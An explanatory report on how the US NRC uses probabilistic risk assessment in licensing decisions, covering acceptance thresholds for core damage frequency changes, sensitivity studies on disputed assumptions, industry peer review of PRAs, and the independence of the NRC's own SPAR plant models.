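| ΔCDF per reactor-year | How the NRC treats the request |
|---|---|
| Below 10⁻⁶ | Considers it whether or not the licensee has calculated the total CDF |
| 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | Considers it if the licensee can reasonably show that the total CDF is below 10⁻⁴ |
| Above 10⁻⁵ | Does not normally consider it |

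If there are signs that the total is considerably above 10⁻⁴, the staff expect the licensee to look for ways to reduce it, even if the increase is very small. The corresponding limits for large early release frequency (LERF) are ten times lower, and a request should satisfy both sets. The NRC derived the limits from its safety goals, under which the risk from a nuclear plant should be no more than 0.1 per cent of the other risks that people nearby face.

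NRC staff acknowledge that they could, in theory, have let licensees drop every safety measure that the law did not require. They chose to allow only small increases in risk because risk estimates are uncertain and new safety problems keep emerging, even in a mature industry.

For the invented request to test the diesels less often, Team A calculated a ΔCDF of 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ and Team B calculated 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, on opposite sides of the 10⁻⁶ threshold. If the plant's total CDF from all accidents is 3 × 10⁻⁵, the NRC can consider the request on either estimate. Team B's estimate would draw more technical review and management attention, but exceeding 10⁻⁶ would not by itself determine whether the NRC approves the request.

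The NRC staff call the boundaries "indicative values only", which is sensible because an estimate can easily cross one. The NRC compares mean values with these boundaries. Suppose Team A gives the diesels' failure probability a lognormal distribution whose 95th percentile is five times its median. The state-of-knowledge correlation then raises the team's ΔCDF from 4.2 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁶, just above the 10⁻⁶ boundary, although the plant has not changed.

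### When does a factor of ten change the decision?

The effect of a tenfold disagreement depends on where the two estimates fall. These invented cases assume that all the other principles are met.

| Lower ΔCDF | Higher ΔCDF | Total CDF | Effect of the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | None, because both increases are very small |
| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Closer review on the higher estimate, but approval is possible on both |
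| 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | Approval is possible only on the lower estimate |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Approval is normally possible only on the lower estimate |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | None, because both increases are normally too large |

The band from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ spans a factor of ten, so if a licensee's estimate lies inside it, another team's estimate that is ten times higher will be at or above the upper limit. If the licensee's estimate is below 10⁻⁷, one ten times higher will still be below 10⁻⁶.

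Disagreement about the total core damage frequency (CDF) can affect whether the NRC can consider a request, even when the teams agree on the change (ΔCDF). With a ΔCDF of 4 × 10⁻⁶, the NRC could consider the request if the total were 2 × 10⁻⁵ but not if it were 2 × 10⁻⁴.

On the other hand, a large disagreement about total CDF may not affect ΔCDF. Suppose the invented licensee wants to modify a valve that matters only after a pipe break. The cut sets for loss of grid power are the same before and after the modification, so they cancel in the subtraction. Teams A and B could differ by a factor of 13 on those accidents and still agree on the effect of the valve.

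### Testing the disputed assumptions

A licensee does not normally have a second team's estimate to compare with its own, so it has to find out for itself whether other reasonable assumptions would change the decision. Drouin and colleagues' guidance on uncertainty sets out a process for this. The NRC developed it alongside the industry's guidance, EPRI's *Treatment of Parameter and Model Uncertainty for Probabilistic Risk Assessments* (2008).

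The analysts first establish which PRA results the decision depends on and what the model leaves out. If they cannot show that an omitted item is too small to matter, they must add it to the analysis or limit the request so that the omission no longer affects it. They then calculate the results with parameter uncertainty included. Where experts have no agreed model, they next run sensitivity studies, in which they change an assumption and recalculate.

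EPRI lists common sources of model uncertainty and gives guidance on choosing a reasonable range for each and combining them sensibly. It also works through an example for a representative boiling water reactor, with sensitivity cases for human error and common-cause failure, the two subjects Teams A and B disagree about.

The request to test the diesels less often is another example. Team A has now added a 1 per cent common-cause fraction to its model, and it varies both that figure and its estimate for the last operator action.

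| Common-cause fraction | Probability that operators fail | ΔCDF per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 0.1 | 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 5 per cent | 0.1 | 7.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| 1 per cent | 0.5 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 5 per cent | 0.5 | 3.6 × 10⁻⁶ |

The result stays below 10⁻⁶ if only the common-cause fraction is changed, but rises above it if only the operator estimate is changed. At a plant with a total CDF of 3 × 10⁻⁵, the NRC could consider the request in all four cases, so neither dispute has to be settled. At a plant with a total of 1.2 × 10⁻⁴, the operator estimate would decide the outcome, making it what the NRC calls a key source of uncertainty, one where the analyst's choice influences the decision. The reviewers would then do better to spend their time on that estimate than on the diesels.

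If a plausible assumption takes the result over a relevant limit, Drouin and colleagues allow the licensee to redefine the request, refine the analysis, or propose compensatory measures or monitoring. The hypothetical licensee could, for example, ask for a smaller increase in the time between tests.

According to EPRI, the purpose of this analysis is to provide reasonable assurance that uncertainty has not unduly influenced the decision. This is easier to achieve than finding the true CDF, but it depends on the analysts testing the right assumptions over a wide enough range. If Team A regarded 0.2 as the highest reasonable probability of operator failure, its highest ΔCDF would be 1.4 × 10⁻⁶, less than half of Team B's. Because the NRC and EPRI coordinated their guidance, licensees and reviewers are likely to look for uncertainty in the same places. This reduces disagreement, but no sensitivity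 study will include a failure that neither side has thought of.

### Defence in depth

The NRC relies on defence in depth partly to deal with such failures. NRC staff describe four layers: a robust design, prevention of core damage, containment of any radioactivity released from the core, and protection of the public through measures such as evacuation. They value these layers because a plant may fail in a way that engineers did not foresee, and that neither the PRA nor a traditional analysis would therefore include.

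A licensee must consider seven questions about how its change would affect the layers. Two are directly relevant to the dispute between Teams A and B. One is whether the change would introduce a new shared cause of failure, make an existing one more likely, link components in a new way or weaken a defence against joint failure. For example, if tests were less frequent, contaminated fuel could remain unnoticed in both diesel tanks for longer. The licensee must judge this separately even if the PRA includes common-cause failure. The other question is whether the change would make human error significantly more likely, or create important new operator tasks that the licensee cannot show to be highly reliable.

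Neither question requires the teams to agree on a probability. The NRC can therefore refuse a request with a very small ΔCDF if the change would remove an important layer of protection. The staff also check that procedures and temporary measures are not replacing engineered equipment too often. A licensee that offered extra inspections to make up for weaker diesels would have to show that it was not relying too heavily on those inspections.

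A similar safeguard applies when a licensee combines several changes so that some offset others. The licensee should not balance an increase in risk from relatively likely events, such as a broken steam generator tube, against a reduction in risk from unlikely ones, such as earthquakes. Otherwise, a doubtful earthquake model could hide a real increase in risk from the more likely events.

These rules let the NRC make decisions without resolving every disagreement between models. But because the staff base each decision on their own judgement of the whole application, outsiders can find it hard to tell how much the PRA contributed. Licensees also have little reason to reduce a disagreement that would not change the decision.

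### Reactors not cooled by ordinary water

Designers of reactors cooled by gas, liquid metal or molten salt have much less operating experience to draw on. Core damage is not a useful end point for some of these designs, because the fuel is already liquid. ASME and ANS issued a separate standard for these reactors, RA-S-1.4-2021, in February 2021. Its users must follow an accident through to its radiological consequences and consider all sources of radioactivity on the site, not only the reactor core. The standard covers all hazards and operating states except fires inside a plant at low power or during shutdown, and analysts can apply it from the design stage onwards.

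In March 2022 the NRC endorsed this standard and a matching NEI peer review procedure in a trial guide, Regulatory Guide 1.247. The staff modelled the guide on Regulatory Guide 1.200 but dropped the concept of a base PRA, which suits a finished plant better than a design that is still changing. According to NRC's *Endorsement of ASME/ANS RA-S-1.4 Probabilistic Risk Assessment Standard*, a two-year trial began in May 2022, and in early 2024 the staff decided to extend it to gain more experience, including with peer reviews.

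On 20 August 2026 the agency reissued the guide for trial use with minimal changes. The Federal Register notice, NRC's *Acceptability of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Non-Light Water Reactor Risk-Informed Activities* (2026), says the remaining technical issues are best resolved by testing the guide against actual applications. The public can comment until 19 October 2026, after which a three-year trial will begin. The guide still does not contain final staff positions more than four years after it was first published.

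### Have the reforms of 2025 changed the guidance?

In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed the NRC to revise its regulations wholesale. The agency has since proposed major changes. After a meeting in July 2026, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (2026) reported that one set of proposals would use a graded approach that reflects the different risks of large reactors, small modular reactors and microreactors.

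The NRC has also introduced Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors of any type, which took effect on 29 April 2026. Congress had called for such rules years before the executive order. According to the law firm Orrick's summary, *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), applicants must consider risk explicitly through PRA but have some flexibility over methods. In August 2026, NRC staff proposed a further guide on overall measures of risk and the levels that plants should aim for (NRC, 2026).

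None of these measures replaces Regulatory Guide 1.200 or 1.174, and the NRC said it reissued Regulatory Guide 1.247 because of unresolved technical issues. So far, the reforms appear to have changed the surrounding rules more than the PRA guidance itself.

That could still change, because the guides depend on regulations that the NRC is rewriting. At present, only holders of a combined licence, which covers both construction and operation, must upgrade their PRAs every four years to cover the hazards and operating states in newly endorsed standards. For most older plants, using PRA to support a request is voluntary. In a 2022 draft of the fourth revision of Regulatory Guide 1.200, NRC staff anticipated rules that would also require a PRA for new plants licensed by the older two-step route, a construction permit followed by an operating licence.

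## How does industry peer review work, and what does it catch?

The NRC leaves most of the examination of a licensee's base PRA to peer reviewers, who are analysts from other power companies, reactor vendors and consulting firms. They grade the PRA against the ASME/ANS standard, usually during a one-week visit, and write up the weaknesses they find. They do not build their own model, so a peer review never produces a second core damage frequency (CDF) to compare with the licensee's.

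### From NEI 00-02 to NEI 17-07

Groups of reactor owners developed the review programme while ASME was still writing its standard. NEI published the procedure as NEI 00-02, and the owners applied it at every US plant over several years. NRC's *Determining the Technical Adequacy of Probabilistic Risk Assessment Results for Risk-Informed Activities* (2006), a plan for the agency's own reviewers, reports that the reviews at all but one plant used criteria partly independent of the ASME standard. A favourable review therefore did not show that a PRA met the standard.

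NEI compared its criteria for a Grade 3 PRA with the ASME requirements for Capability Category II and found that its criteria omitted some of the ASME requirements. It asked licensees to check their PRAs against the omitted requirements. This self-assessment became an appendix in the first revision of NEI 00-02, *Industry PRA Peer Review Process Guidelines* (2006).

Later reviews used the standard directly. NEI 05-04, *Process for Performing Follow-on PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME PRA Standard* (2005), covered repeat reviews. NEI had a draft procedure for fire PRAs by December 2008, and NEI (2012) added one for external hazards. NEI 17-07 merged these documents, and the NRC endorsed its second revision in 2020.

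A December 2018 draft of NEI 17-07, which an NEI adviser sent to NRC staff, describes the process in detail (Anderson, 2018). Its margins contain the staff's comments, which are individual remarks and not agency positions. NEI revised the text again before the NRC endorsed it, so some details may have changed.

### Who sits on the team?

NEI recommends five to eight reviewers for a full review. The leader should have at least ten years' experience in nuclear PRA. Each member should have at least five years' experience in nuclear plants or nuclear PRA, and should have helped produce at least one PRA of the kind under review. Members normally also need previous peer review experience, though the licensee whose PRA they are reviewing can waive this.

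The host approves every member of the team. In a template letter attached to the draft, the organisers also ask the host to name staff who can review other companies' PRAs in return. The reviewers therefore know the work well, but the host's analysts may later review some of these reviewers' own PRAs.

Only people who worked on the PRA are automatically excluded from reviewing it. A reviewer may come from another plant owned by the same company, or from a contractor that is doing other work for the host. The host may also let someone with a connection to one part of the PRA review a different part, provided that the final report mentions it. NEI justifies this by saying that a team can find it difficult to be both fully independent and sufficiently expert. The pool of qualified people is small, particularly for fires and earthquakes.

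### The week of the review

Before asking for a review, the host grades its own PRA against each supporting requirement and lists the documents that support each grade. The reviewers use this list to navigate the PRA and spend about a working week reading before they travel.

In the sample timetable, the team meets on Sunday evening to agree on how to apply the criteria. The host presents its model on Monday morning, and several reviewers walk through the plant that afternoon. Groups of two or three then work through the technical elements, and the whole team agrees on the grades. Reviewers may ask the host to change an assumption and rerun the model. On Friday afternoon they present their preliminary findings to the host's managers.

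The review schedule is tight. Before the 2022 rewrite, the fire part of the standard alone had 169 requirements, or more than thirty a day for the team. Anderson's draft describes the review as "a sampling process, not an exhaustive quality assurance process."

In several comments, the NRC objected to any suggestion that reviewers could pass over a requirement entirely. In response, NEI changed a passage that let a lead reviewer "skip" some requirements. The revised passage lets the lead reviewer only designate them as not applicable. The separate standard for advanced reactors, as quoted in NEI's *Performance of PRA Peer Reviews Using the ASME/ANS Advanced Non-LWR PRA Standard* (2020), is clearer. Under that standard, reviewers must address every relevant supporting requirement, although they need not check every aspect of the PRA.

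Even when reviewers consider every requirement, they check only a sample of the model's entries. If a PRA contains 400 component failure probabilities, five of them wrong, a reviewer who checks 40 at random will miss all five errors about 59 per cent of the time. If the analysts had misunderstood a definition and got half of the 400 wrong, almost any sample would reveal the mistake. An experienced reviewer will do better than random sampling by starting with the entries that contribute most to the CDF, but sampling is still much better at finding systematic mistakes than isolated ones.

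### How reviewers grade a requirement and write a finding

For each supporting requirement, reviewers decide whether the PRA meets it, and at which capability category, based on the preponderance of the evidence. For example, a PRA meets the requirement to define component boundaries if the analysts defined them properly for most systems and forgot a few, and the reviewers record the omissions separately. It does not meet the requirement if the analysts never defined any boundaries.

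The team is supposed to reach a consensus on each grade, which the draft defines in one passage as agreement by a majority and in another as agreement by everyone. A reviewer who disagrees can have a dissenting opinion recorded, but NEI describes this as "a highly undesirable situation" for the host and wants it only in exceptional cases. An NRC commenter argued that a failure to reach consensus should count as some type of finding, but it still did not count as one in the December text.

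Reviewers write up each problem as a "fact and observation" (F&O), with its significance and a possible solution. The most important kind is a finding, which the licensee must address to make the PRA technically adequate or to keep it reliably up to date. Acting on a suggestion is optional, and other F&Os record good practice. Reviewers are expected to write a finding whenever a PRA fails to meet a requirement, but they can also write one about a requirement the PRA meets.

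The host can comment once on the draft report. The review team should not withdraw a finding because the host promises to fix the problem, but it may check small changes, such as correcting a simple calculation error, that the host completes before the final report. An NRC commenter warned that a similar allowance elsewhere had gradually expanded from easy fixes to open-ended work.

This process would catch some of the differences between Teams A and B. Reviewers would notice that Team A's original model left out common-cause failure of the diesels and would write a finding. They would have much less reason to object to Team A's estimate of 0.1 for the last operator action, or to Team B's 0.5. The review sheets do not prescribe probabilities, and NEI asks a reviewer who criticises part of a PRA to cite a generally accepted reference where appropriate. Reviewers could ask for better reasoning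 behind either number, but they would have no accepted value to replace it with.

An NRC commenter gave a similar example involving batteries. A reviewer at one plant might write an F&O because the analysts assumed that batteries designed to last four hours would last six. If another plant had no such F&O, its analysts might still have assumed six hours. Its reviewers might have overlooked the assumption or, from their own experience, considered it reasonable.

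### The NRC's pilot at five plants

The NRC checked whether its own staff would find the same weaknesses as the industry. Tschiltz describes visits to five sites between June 2004 and March 2005: Columbia in Washington state, Limerick in Pennsylvania, South Texas, San Onofre in California and Surry in Virginia. Each licensee was using its PRA to support a request to change its licence.

The review team was made up of NRC staff and contractors, some of whom had helped write the ASME standard or the regulatory guide. They read part of the documentation at NEI's offices in Washington and then spent a week at each site. Usually at least two people examined each technical area. The team graded every supporting requirement before looking at the licensee's self-assessment or its peer review, then compared the results.

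The staff's grades generally agreed with the licensees'. Some differences arose because the two sides interpreted a requirement differently, and others because the documents did not show whether the analysts had met it. Tschiltz also acknowledges that the staff may have wrongly judged some requirements unmet, because they had only a week and the licensees' reviews had taken longer. The staff made only a few findings that the licensees had not already made, and they concluded that peer review was an effective and efficient way to identify weaknesses.

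However, the two sides often agreed that a requirement was not met. Tschiltz lists more than forty requirements that most of the plants failed to meet or that reviewers had assessed inconsistently. Some of these requirements are directly relevant to why teams get different answers.

| Requirement | What NRC staff saw at the five plants |
|---|---|
| IE-A10: events affecting several reactors | At least one event missing at every multi-unit site |
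| HR-A3: work practices that could disable redundant equipment together | A cursory search, if any |
| HR-D7: check that probabilities of human error before an accident are reasonable | No evidence of a check |
| DA-A1: component boundaries | Little attention to defining them |
| QU-A2: mean CDF | Full propagation of uncertainty by one licensee |
| QU-D4: check of minor cut sets | Done by one licensee, without explicit documentation |
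| QU-E2: key sources of model uncertainty | Not addressed by any licensee |
| LE-G7: sources of uncertainty in the large early release frequency | Not documented by any licensee |

HR-G6 is the corresponding check on operators' errors during an accident, and the staff described it as similar to HR-D7 but more important. HR-G6 would apply to the last operator action in the invented example, and HR-A3 concerns one of the ways both diesels could fail together. The pilot therefore showed weak compliance with some of the requirements most relevant to the teams' disagreement.

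For QU-E2, the analysts could not have followed the NRC's definition of a key source of uncertainty, because the NRC wrote it after the licensees had finished these PRAs and after the original peer reviews. But most of the PRAs did not identify any significant uncertainties or assumptions, so a regulator reading them would have had difficulty working out which assumptions to question.

The industry's reviewers were sometimes too lenient. At three sites, the peer review or self-assessment had found that the PRA met IE-A10, but NRC staff could not tell whether or how the analysts had dealt with events affecting several reactors. Most licensees said they had not used expert judgement, although they had clearly used it throughout. The peer reviewers accepted this because they thought the requirement on expert judgement covered only the formal questioning of experts. They also marked several inapplicable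 requirements as met, which Tschiltz considers a minor problem.

The NRC also found a potential conflict of interest in at least one licensee's peer review. Some reviewers had provided the licensee with support before or after the review, and some came from an organisation that supported it. The licensee said that nobody had reviewed their own work. The NRC staff replied that the arrangement still clearly had the potential for an organisational conflict of interest, which licensees should avoid.

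### What did the pilot test?

The pilot tested whether two groups using the same standard would find the same weaknesses in the same documents. The result is useful because licensees have an incentive to overlook faults in their own PRAs, and the NRC found little sign that they had done so on a large scale. But it supports peer review less strongly than the staff's conclusion suggests.

At four of the five plants, the staff compared their grades with the licensee's self-assessment, which combined an older peer review with the licensee's later checks. San Onofre was the only plant where they could compare their grades directly with a peer review against the ASME standard. At the other four, a weakness that the peer reviewers had missed could have counted as known if the licensee had found it afterwards.

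Tschiltz does not report what proportion of the grades agreed, so "general agreement" is hard to interpret. Two reviewers who pass most requirements will often agree by chance. If each passed a random 90 per cent of them, they would give the same grade 82 per cent of the time.

The NRC's reviewers read the licensee's model and judged whether the analysts had followed the requirements. They did not test whether a second team would reach the same CDF, which would have required that team to model each plant without seeing the first team's work. The NRC acknowledged in its 2006 review plan that analysts may make different assumptions and still satisfy both the standard and the peer reviewers.

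The same plan gave NRC staff reasons to audit a PRA after a peer review, which the pilot team had asked for. Some of these involve the numbers themselves:

- The accidents that contribute most to the results differ from those at similar plants, and no feature of the design explains why.
- The CDF or large early release frequency differs considerably from the licensee's earlier estimates without a sufficient explanation.
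- A result makes no intuitive sense, such as a CDF that falls when equipment is out of service.

An auditor following the first of these might have asked why analysts at Callaway and Wolf Creek, two plants of the same design, gave very different estimates for the same flood. A peer reviewer at either plant could have approved its flood analysis without knowing about the other plant's.

### Uneven reviews

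By 2014 NRC staff had seen many more reviews, including the first large group for fires and other hazards. In a draft on handling findings, an NRC working group (2014) wrote that the quality of recent reviews "may vary considerably", especially for PRAs of anything other than internal events. Some hosts had asked for a review before the PRA was complete. In other cases the methods were still changing, or the team lacked expertise because too few qualified people were available. New reviewers were gaining experience, but older ones were retiring or leaving the industry, so the total was not growing.

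The working group also complained that licensees too often dismissed findings as "documentation only". If reviewers cannot find the analysis behind a number, the documents may be incomplete, or the analysts may never have done the work. An industry commenter replied that reviewers who could not find the analysis had to write a finding against the technical requirement itself, so a finding about documentation should concern only documentation. The NRC staff agreed, but said licensees were also using the phrase to explain away technical findings.

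Reviewers' qualifications have also been questioned. According to an undated NRC working-group paper, the standard and the industry guidance set clear requirements for them, but questions still occasionally came up after a review was over, which was awkward for both the agency and the licensee. One comment on Anderson's draft alleges that reviewers' résumés were updated after the fact on the few occasions when someone questioned their qualifications.

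One of NEI's stated objectives for peer review is to identify, over time, where analysts treat important issues inconsistently. An NRC commenter pointed out that none of the peer review documents provided a way to collect and report this information, and recommended deleting the objective. NEI kept it in its 2020 guidance for advanced reactors. The final reports generally belong to the host, although the organisation that sponsors a review may keep a copy and compile statistics. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on the impressions of NRC staff who have read many reviews. One of them criticised the draft's aim of making reviews gradually more consistent, writing that still having this aim after almost twenty years meant "perhaps doing something fundamentally wrong."

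### How licensees close findings

For years the industry had no formal procedure for deciding whether a licensee had resolved a finding. Each time a licensee used its PRA to support a request, it had to relist the findings from its latest peer review and explain what it had done about them. NRC staff often asked further questions. The licensee could commission a new peer review, but this was expensive and might produce new findings. The pilot team had already warned licensees not to put off resolving findings indefinitely just because a particular request did not depend on them.

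The 2014 working group considered five ways to close a finding:

| Who would close the finding? | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The original review team | It already understands the problem | Its members are difficult to reassemble |
| A new peer review team | It takes a fresh look at the PRA | It needs more of the scarce reviewers |
| NRC staff | Later questions become much less likely | It takes as much work as a licensing review |
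| The licensee | It costs little extra | It is not fully independent |
| A mixture, depending on the finding | The effort can match the problem | Someone must first classify the findings |

Industry commenters argued that a company could use an employee who had not worked on the PRA. The NRC staff were willing to explore the idea but doubted that such an employee would be fully independent. Companies tend to use the same methods at all their plants, so an employee from another plant might have a reason to accept a solution that also affected their own PRA.

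Anderson's draft lets the licensee choose between a new peer review, an NRC review and an "independent assessment". For the last, the licensee hires a team whose members meet the normal requirements for peer reviewers. The team may include people from the original review, and two members usually examine each finding. They check a sample of the model to see whether the licensee has corrected each error everywhere, not only where the original reviewers noticed it.

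Once the team closes a finding, the licensee no longer has to mention it in requests to the NRC, although the agency can still see the records in an audit. The team does not write new findings. If it notices a different problem, it tells the licensee, which follows it up through its own procedures. The closure process therefore gives licensees a good reason to resolve existing findings, but it does little to uncover other problems.

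Formal closure of findings is optional. According to Gilbertson and colleagues, the NRC staff agreed in 2020 that licensees should weigh its costs and benefits for themselves. Before using the PRA, a licensee that leaves a finding open must assess how the finding affects the request, make any necessary changes and document its reasons.

### Reviewing a new method

A peer reviewer normally judges whether analysts have applied a known method properly. If the method is new, someone also has to judge whether it works. The loss of confidence that NRC staff reported in 2020 concerned the review of new methods, for which the 2009 standard had no requirements.

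The industry's earlier solution was a special type of F&O for an "unreviewed analysis method". A team that lacked the time or expertise to judge a method was supposed to flag it for a separate group of experts. An NRC commenter had never seen a team do this. The commenter wrote that reviewers were experts in their fields and found it hard to admit that they could not review something. They would call colleagues or talk among themselves until they felt able to judge the method. Sometimes the licensee later dismissed their finding, saying that the reviewer had not understood the method.

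NEI defines a new method as one developed separately from current practice, or one that fundamentally changes an existing method. According to Gilbertson and colleagues, using a new method counts as upgrading the PRA, so the licensee needs a peer review before relying on the results. The NRC also puts more emphasis on closing findings about a new method before anyone uses it, rather than explaining why they do not matter.

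Anderson's draft sets stricter independence rules for reviews of new methods. People may not review a method that they or their immediate supervisor helped to write, and each review needs more than one reviewer. The reviewers' conclusions should be public, with plant details removed where necessary. The team's approval of a method is not NRC approval.

The reviewers check that the assumptions are valid, that the data are relevant and that the analysts had good reasons for removing any data points. They also have to understand how the new method differs from similar ones, well enough to expect the difference in results. If a new method put the probability of an operator error at 0.1 and an established method put it at 0.5, the reviewers would have to know why. The draft doesn't require this for two established methods, so a peer reviewer can accept either one without explaining the difference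 between them.

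## Why does the regulator keep its own model of every plant, and how independent is it?

The NRC has its own PRAs of every operating plant, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk (SPAR) models. They give the agency a second estimate of a plant's risk, which peer review does not provide. Idaho National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, builds and maintains them under contract. NRC staff use them mostly to judge how serious an event, an equipment fault or an inspection finding was.

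A second model is a useful check only if its builders reached their own conclusions. The SPAR models use their builders' own estimates of equipment failure rates and, to some extent, of human error, but many of the other assumptions come from the licensees' PRAs.

### From two event trees to 72 models

The SPAR models grew out of the Accident Sequence Precursor programme, which the NRC set up in 1979 in response to a review group's report on risk assessment. According to a 2007 NRC staff paper, *Status of the Accident Sequence Precursor Program*, staff search event and inspection reports for incidents that could have led to core damage. If an initiating event occurred, such as a loss of grid power, they calculate the probability that core damage would follow. If equipment was out of order but no initiating event occurred, they calculate how much the fault raised the probability of core damage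 while it lasted. An incident counts as a precursor if the result is 10⁻⁶ or more, and as a significant precursor if it is 10⁻³ or more.

For a loss of grid power at the invented plant, Team A's model would give 1.8 × 10⁻⁵ and Team B's 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. The NRC needed a model to make such calculations. The programme was also meant to partly check PRAs' predictions of which accidents were most important, and a licensee's own PRA could hardly serve as that check.

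In the early 1980s the analysts used two simplified event trees, one for PWRs and one for BWRs. Work on the SPAR models began around 1994, according to the NRC meeting transcript *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Reliability & Probabilistic Risk Assessment Subcomittee* (2005). The second revision gave each site its own model but left out support systems, where plants differ most. The Idaho analysts added these systems in the third revision, along with more initiating events and an uncertainty distribution for each input. The "S" in SPAR now stood for "standardized" instead of "simplified".

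By late 2005 there were 72 third-revision SPAR models covering 103 reactors, because reactors on the same site usually shared a model. The programme had cost $7.2 million, or $100,000 per model, which one committee member called a bargain. The models cost much less than the full PRAs of the early 1980s, partly because they were less detailed and partly because the analysts could draw on each site's existing PRA.

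The NRC later split some models because units on the same site differed in important ways. By 2015 it had 75 models for 99 reactors, according to its *Status of the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk Models*.

### How a SPAR model works

All the SPAR models run on one program, SAPHIRE (Systems Analysis Programs for Hands-on Integrated Reliability Evaluations). Analysts build every model with small event trees and large fault trees, and name components and failures by the same rules. An NRC analyst who has learned to use one model can therefore use all of them.

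The models use average failure rates and initiating-event frequencies from national operating experience. The Idaho analysts linked the models to one master list of data, so they can change a failure rate in every model at once and see the effect on the whole fleet. For human error, they use SPAR-H, a method published by the NRC.

They also standardised some success criteria, including one for "feed and bleed", a way of cooling a PWR when the steam generators no longer work. Operators pump cold water into the reactor and let hot water out through relief valves. In 2005 the criterion in the SPAR models was that two valves had to open, whereas a licensee might have a calculation showing that one was enough.

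At the 2005 meeting, Robert Buell of the Idaho laboratory argued that uniform assumptions make real differences between plants easier to see. If every model uses the same data and rules, an unusually high result is probably due to the plant and not the analyst. The NRC had been unable to separate these two causes in the Individual Plant Examinations.

The subcommittee's chairman, George Apostolakis, was less convinced, because generic data might not apply to a particular plant and don't reflect its safety culture. With generic data, a plant that neglects its diesel generators gets the same failure probability for them as one that maintains them well. Another member, Richard Denning, liked the generic data but wanted sensitivity studies to explain why a plant's own figures differed.

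As a compromise, the NRC uses standard data in the base model but lets staff substitute plant-specific data when they analyse a particular event. The Idaho analysts also add any unusual initiating event that contributes at least 1 per cent of a licensee's CDF.

Licensees' PRAs usually have more detailed fault trees than SPAR models, and licensees' analysts have better access to the plant's emergency procedures. However, by 2015 some SPAR models treated common-cause failure, support systems and loss of grid power in a more sophisticated way.

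### Why not use the licensees' models?

Licensees already have more detailed models, so industry representatives and some in Congress have asked whether the NRC needs its own. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Evaluation of Proposed NRC Modifications to the Probabilistic Risk Assessment Process* (2017) traces the argument.

In December 2003 the NRC's executive director told the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards that the SPAR models allowed the agency to make independent assessments and, together with operating experience and technical reviews, gave it a sound basis for decisions. In October 2007 the agency sent NEI an evaluation that rejected a switch to licensee models because they were not standardised and did not support independent oversight, and because the NRC would have had difficulty maintaining more than 70 of them.

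In 2016, the NRC reconsidered whether to keep SPAR because senior managers were concerned about its annual cost. Between January and July, staff examined three options: using the licensees' models and buying the software to run them, using only the licensees' results, or keeping SPAR.

The managers soon told staff to stop work on the second option, although the industry preferred it. They thought accepting a licensee's results without independent verification would conflict with the NRC's role as an independent regulator. They later ended work on the first option too, citing preliminary costs and a lack of interest from the industry. Two NRC offices had made separate cost estimates.

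| Estimate | Keeping SPAR | Using licensee models |
|---|---|---|
| Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, fiscal 2019 | $5.4 million | $6.5–16.9 million |
| Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, fiscal 2025 | $4.5 million | $4.9–6.6 million |
| Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research | $3.0 million in fiscal 2017 | $7.9 million to switch, then $3.2 million a year |

Both offices expected licensee models to cost more even after the transition, so the NRC would not have recovered the cost of switching within the period studied. But the estimates were weak evidence. The reactor office never finished its analysis and did not let the research office comment on its method. Some of its staff did not know the research office had produced an estimate. Licensees were reluctant to share detailed costs, so the reactor office used public labour statistics. The managers saw only the research office's less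 detailed summary.

Neither estimate assigned a monetary value to independence. The staff also left out the value of studying many plants quickly with one program, which would be harder with licensee models because the industry uses at least four software packages. Both staff and industry were also concerned about protecting proprietary data, but NRC managers did not consider this insurmountable because the agency regularly handles such data.

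The NRC Office of the Inspector General recommended that the NRC formally document its position, with reliable and verifiable cost data, so that staff would not have to repeat the work the next time someone asked. It did not say which option was best. The agency agreed with the recommendation, although some managers thought the 2007 letter had already settled the matter.

Independence is a stronger argument against using licensees' results than against using their models. NRC staff could change the failure probability of the last operator action from 0.1 to 0.5 and see the CDF rise fivefold if they had Team A's model, but not if they had only Team A's results.

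But even with a licensee's full model, the staff could miss something it leaves out. If Team A had left out common-cause failure, the staff would have no number to change and would have to notice the gap themselves. Analysts who build their own model have to decide how to represent the diesels, so they are more likely to discover the omission. At the 2005 meeting, Michael Cheok of the NRC said that work with SPAR had drawn attention to common-cause interactions and operator recovery actions that licensees' models might lack. The NRC could pass these back to the licensees.

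### How much of a SPAR model comes from the licensee?

The NRC benchmarked the third-revision models against the licensees' PRAs during visits to the plants. Its analysts then compared cut sets in more detail for 52 models. When they update a model, they still compare its CDF, leading cut sets and the importance of individual components with the licensee's results, if the licensee provides them.

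Some of these comparisons correct facts. If a plant has installed a third diesel, the NRC's model should include it. Others involve judgement, as when a licensee argues that its operators could restart a pump in time. John Schroeder of the Idaho laboratory told the 2005 meeting that regional NRC analysts investigated such claims with an inspector's scepticism. They adjusted their results for the claims they accepted, and the laboratory added the generally relevant ones to the base model. Both kinds of change bring the two models closer, but accepting a licensee's judgement makes the regulator's model more accurate only if the judgement is right.

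Shared research also makes SPAR models and licensees' PRAs more alike. The NRC and the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) have worked together on the technical issues behind the main differences between SPAR and licensee results. They developed a common method for modelling accidents that start in support systems, and by 2015 the NRC had introduced it in every SPAR model. If the method has a flaw, comparing a SPAR model with a licensee's PRA that uses the same method will not reveal it.

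The NRC also depends on licensees for information about their plants. In 2005 Cheok said that nothing required licensees to tell the agency when they updated their PRAs. They tended to report a change only when an event or inspection finding made it relevant. Reporting updates was still voluntary when Zoulis (2021), in *PRA Counterpart Meeting*, asked licensees for PRA information and warned that outdated SPAR models could add time to oversight or licensing.

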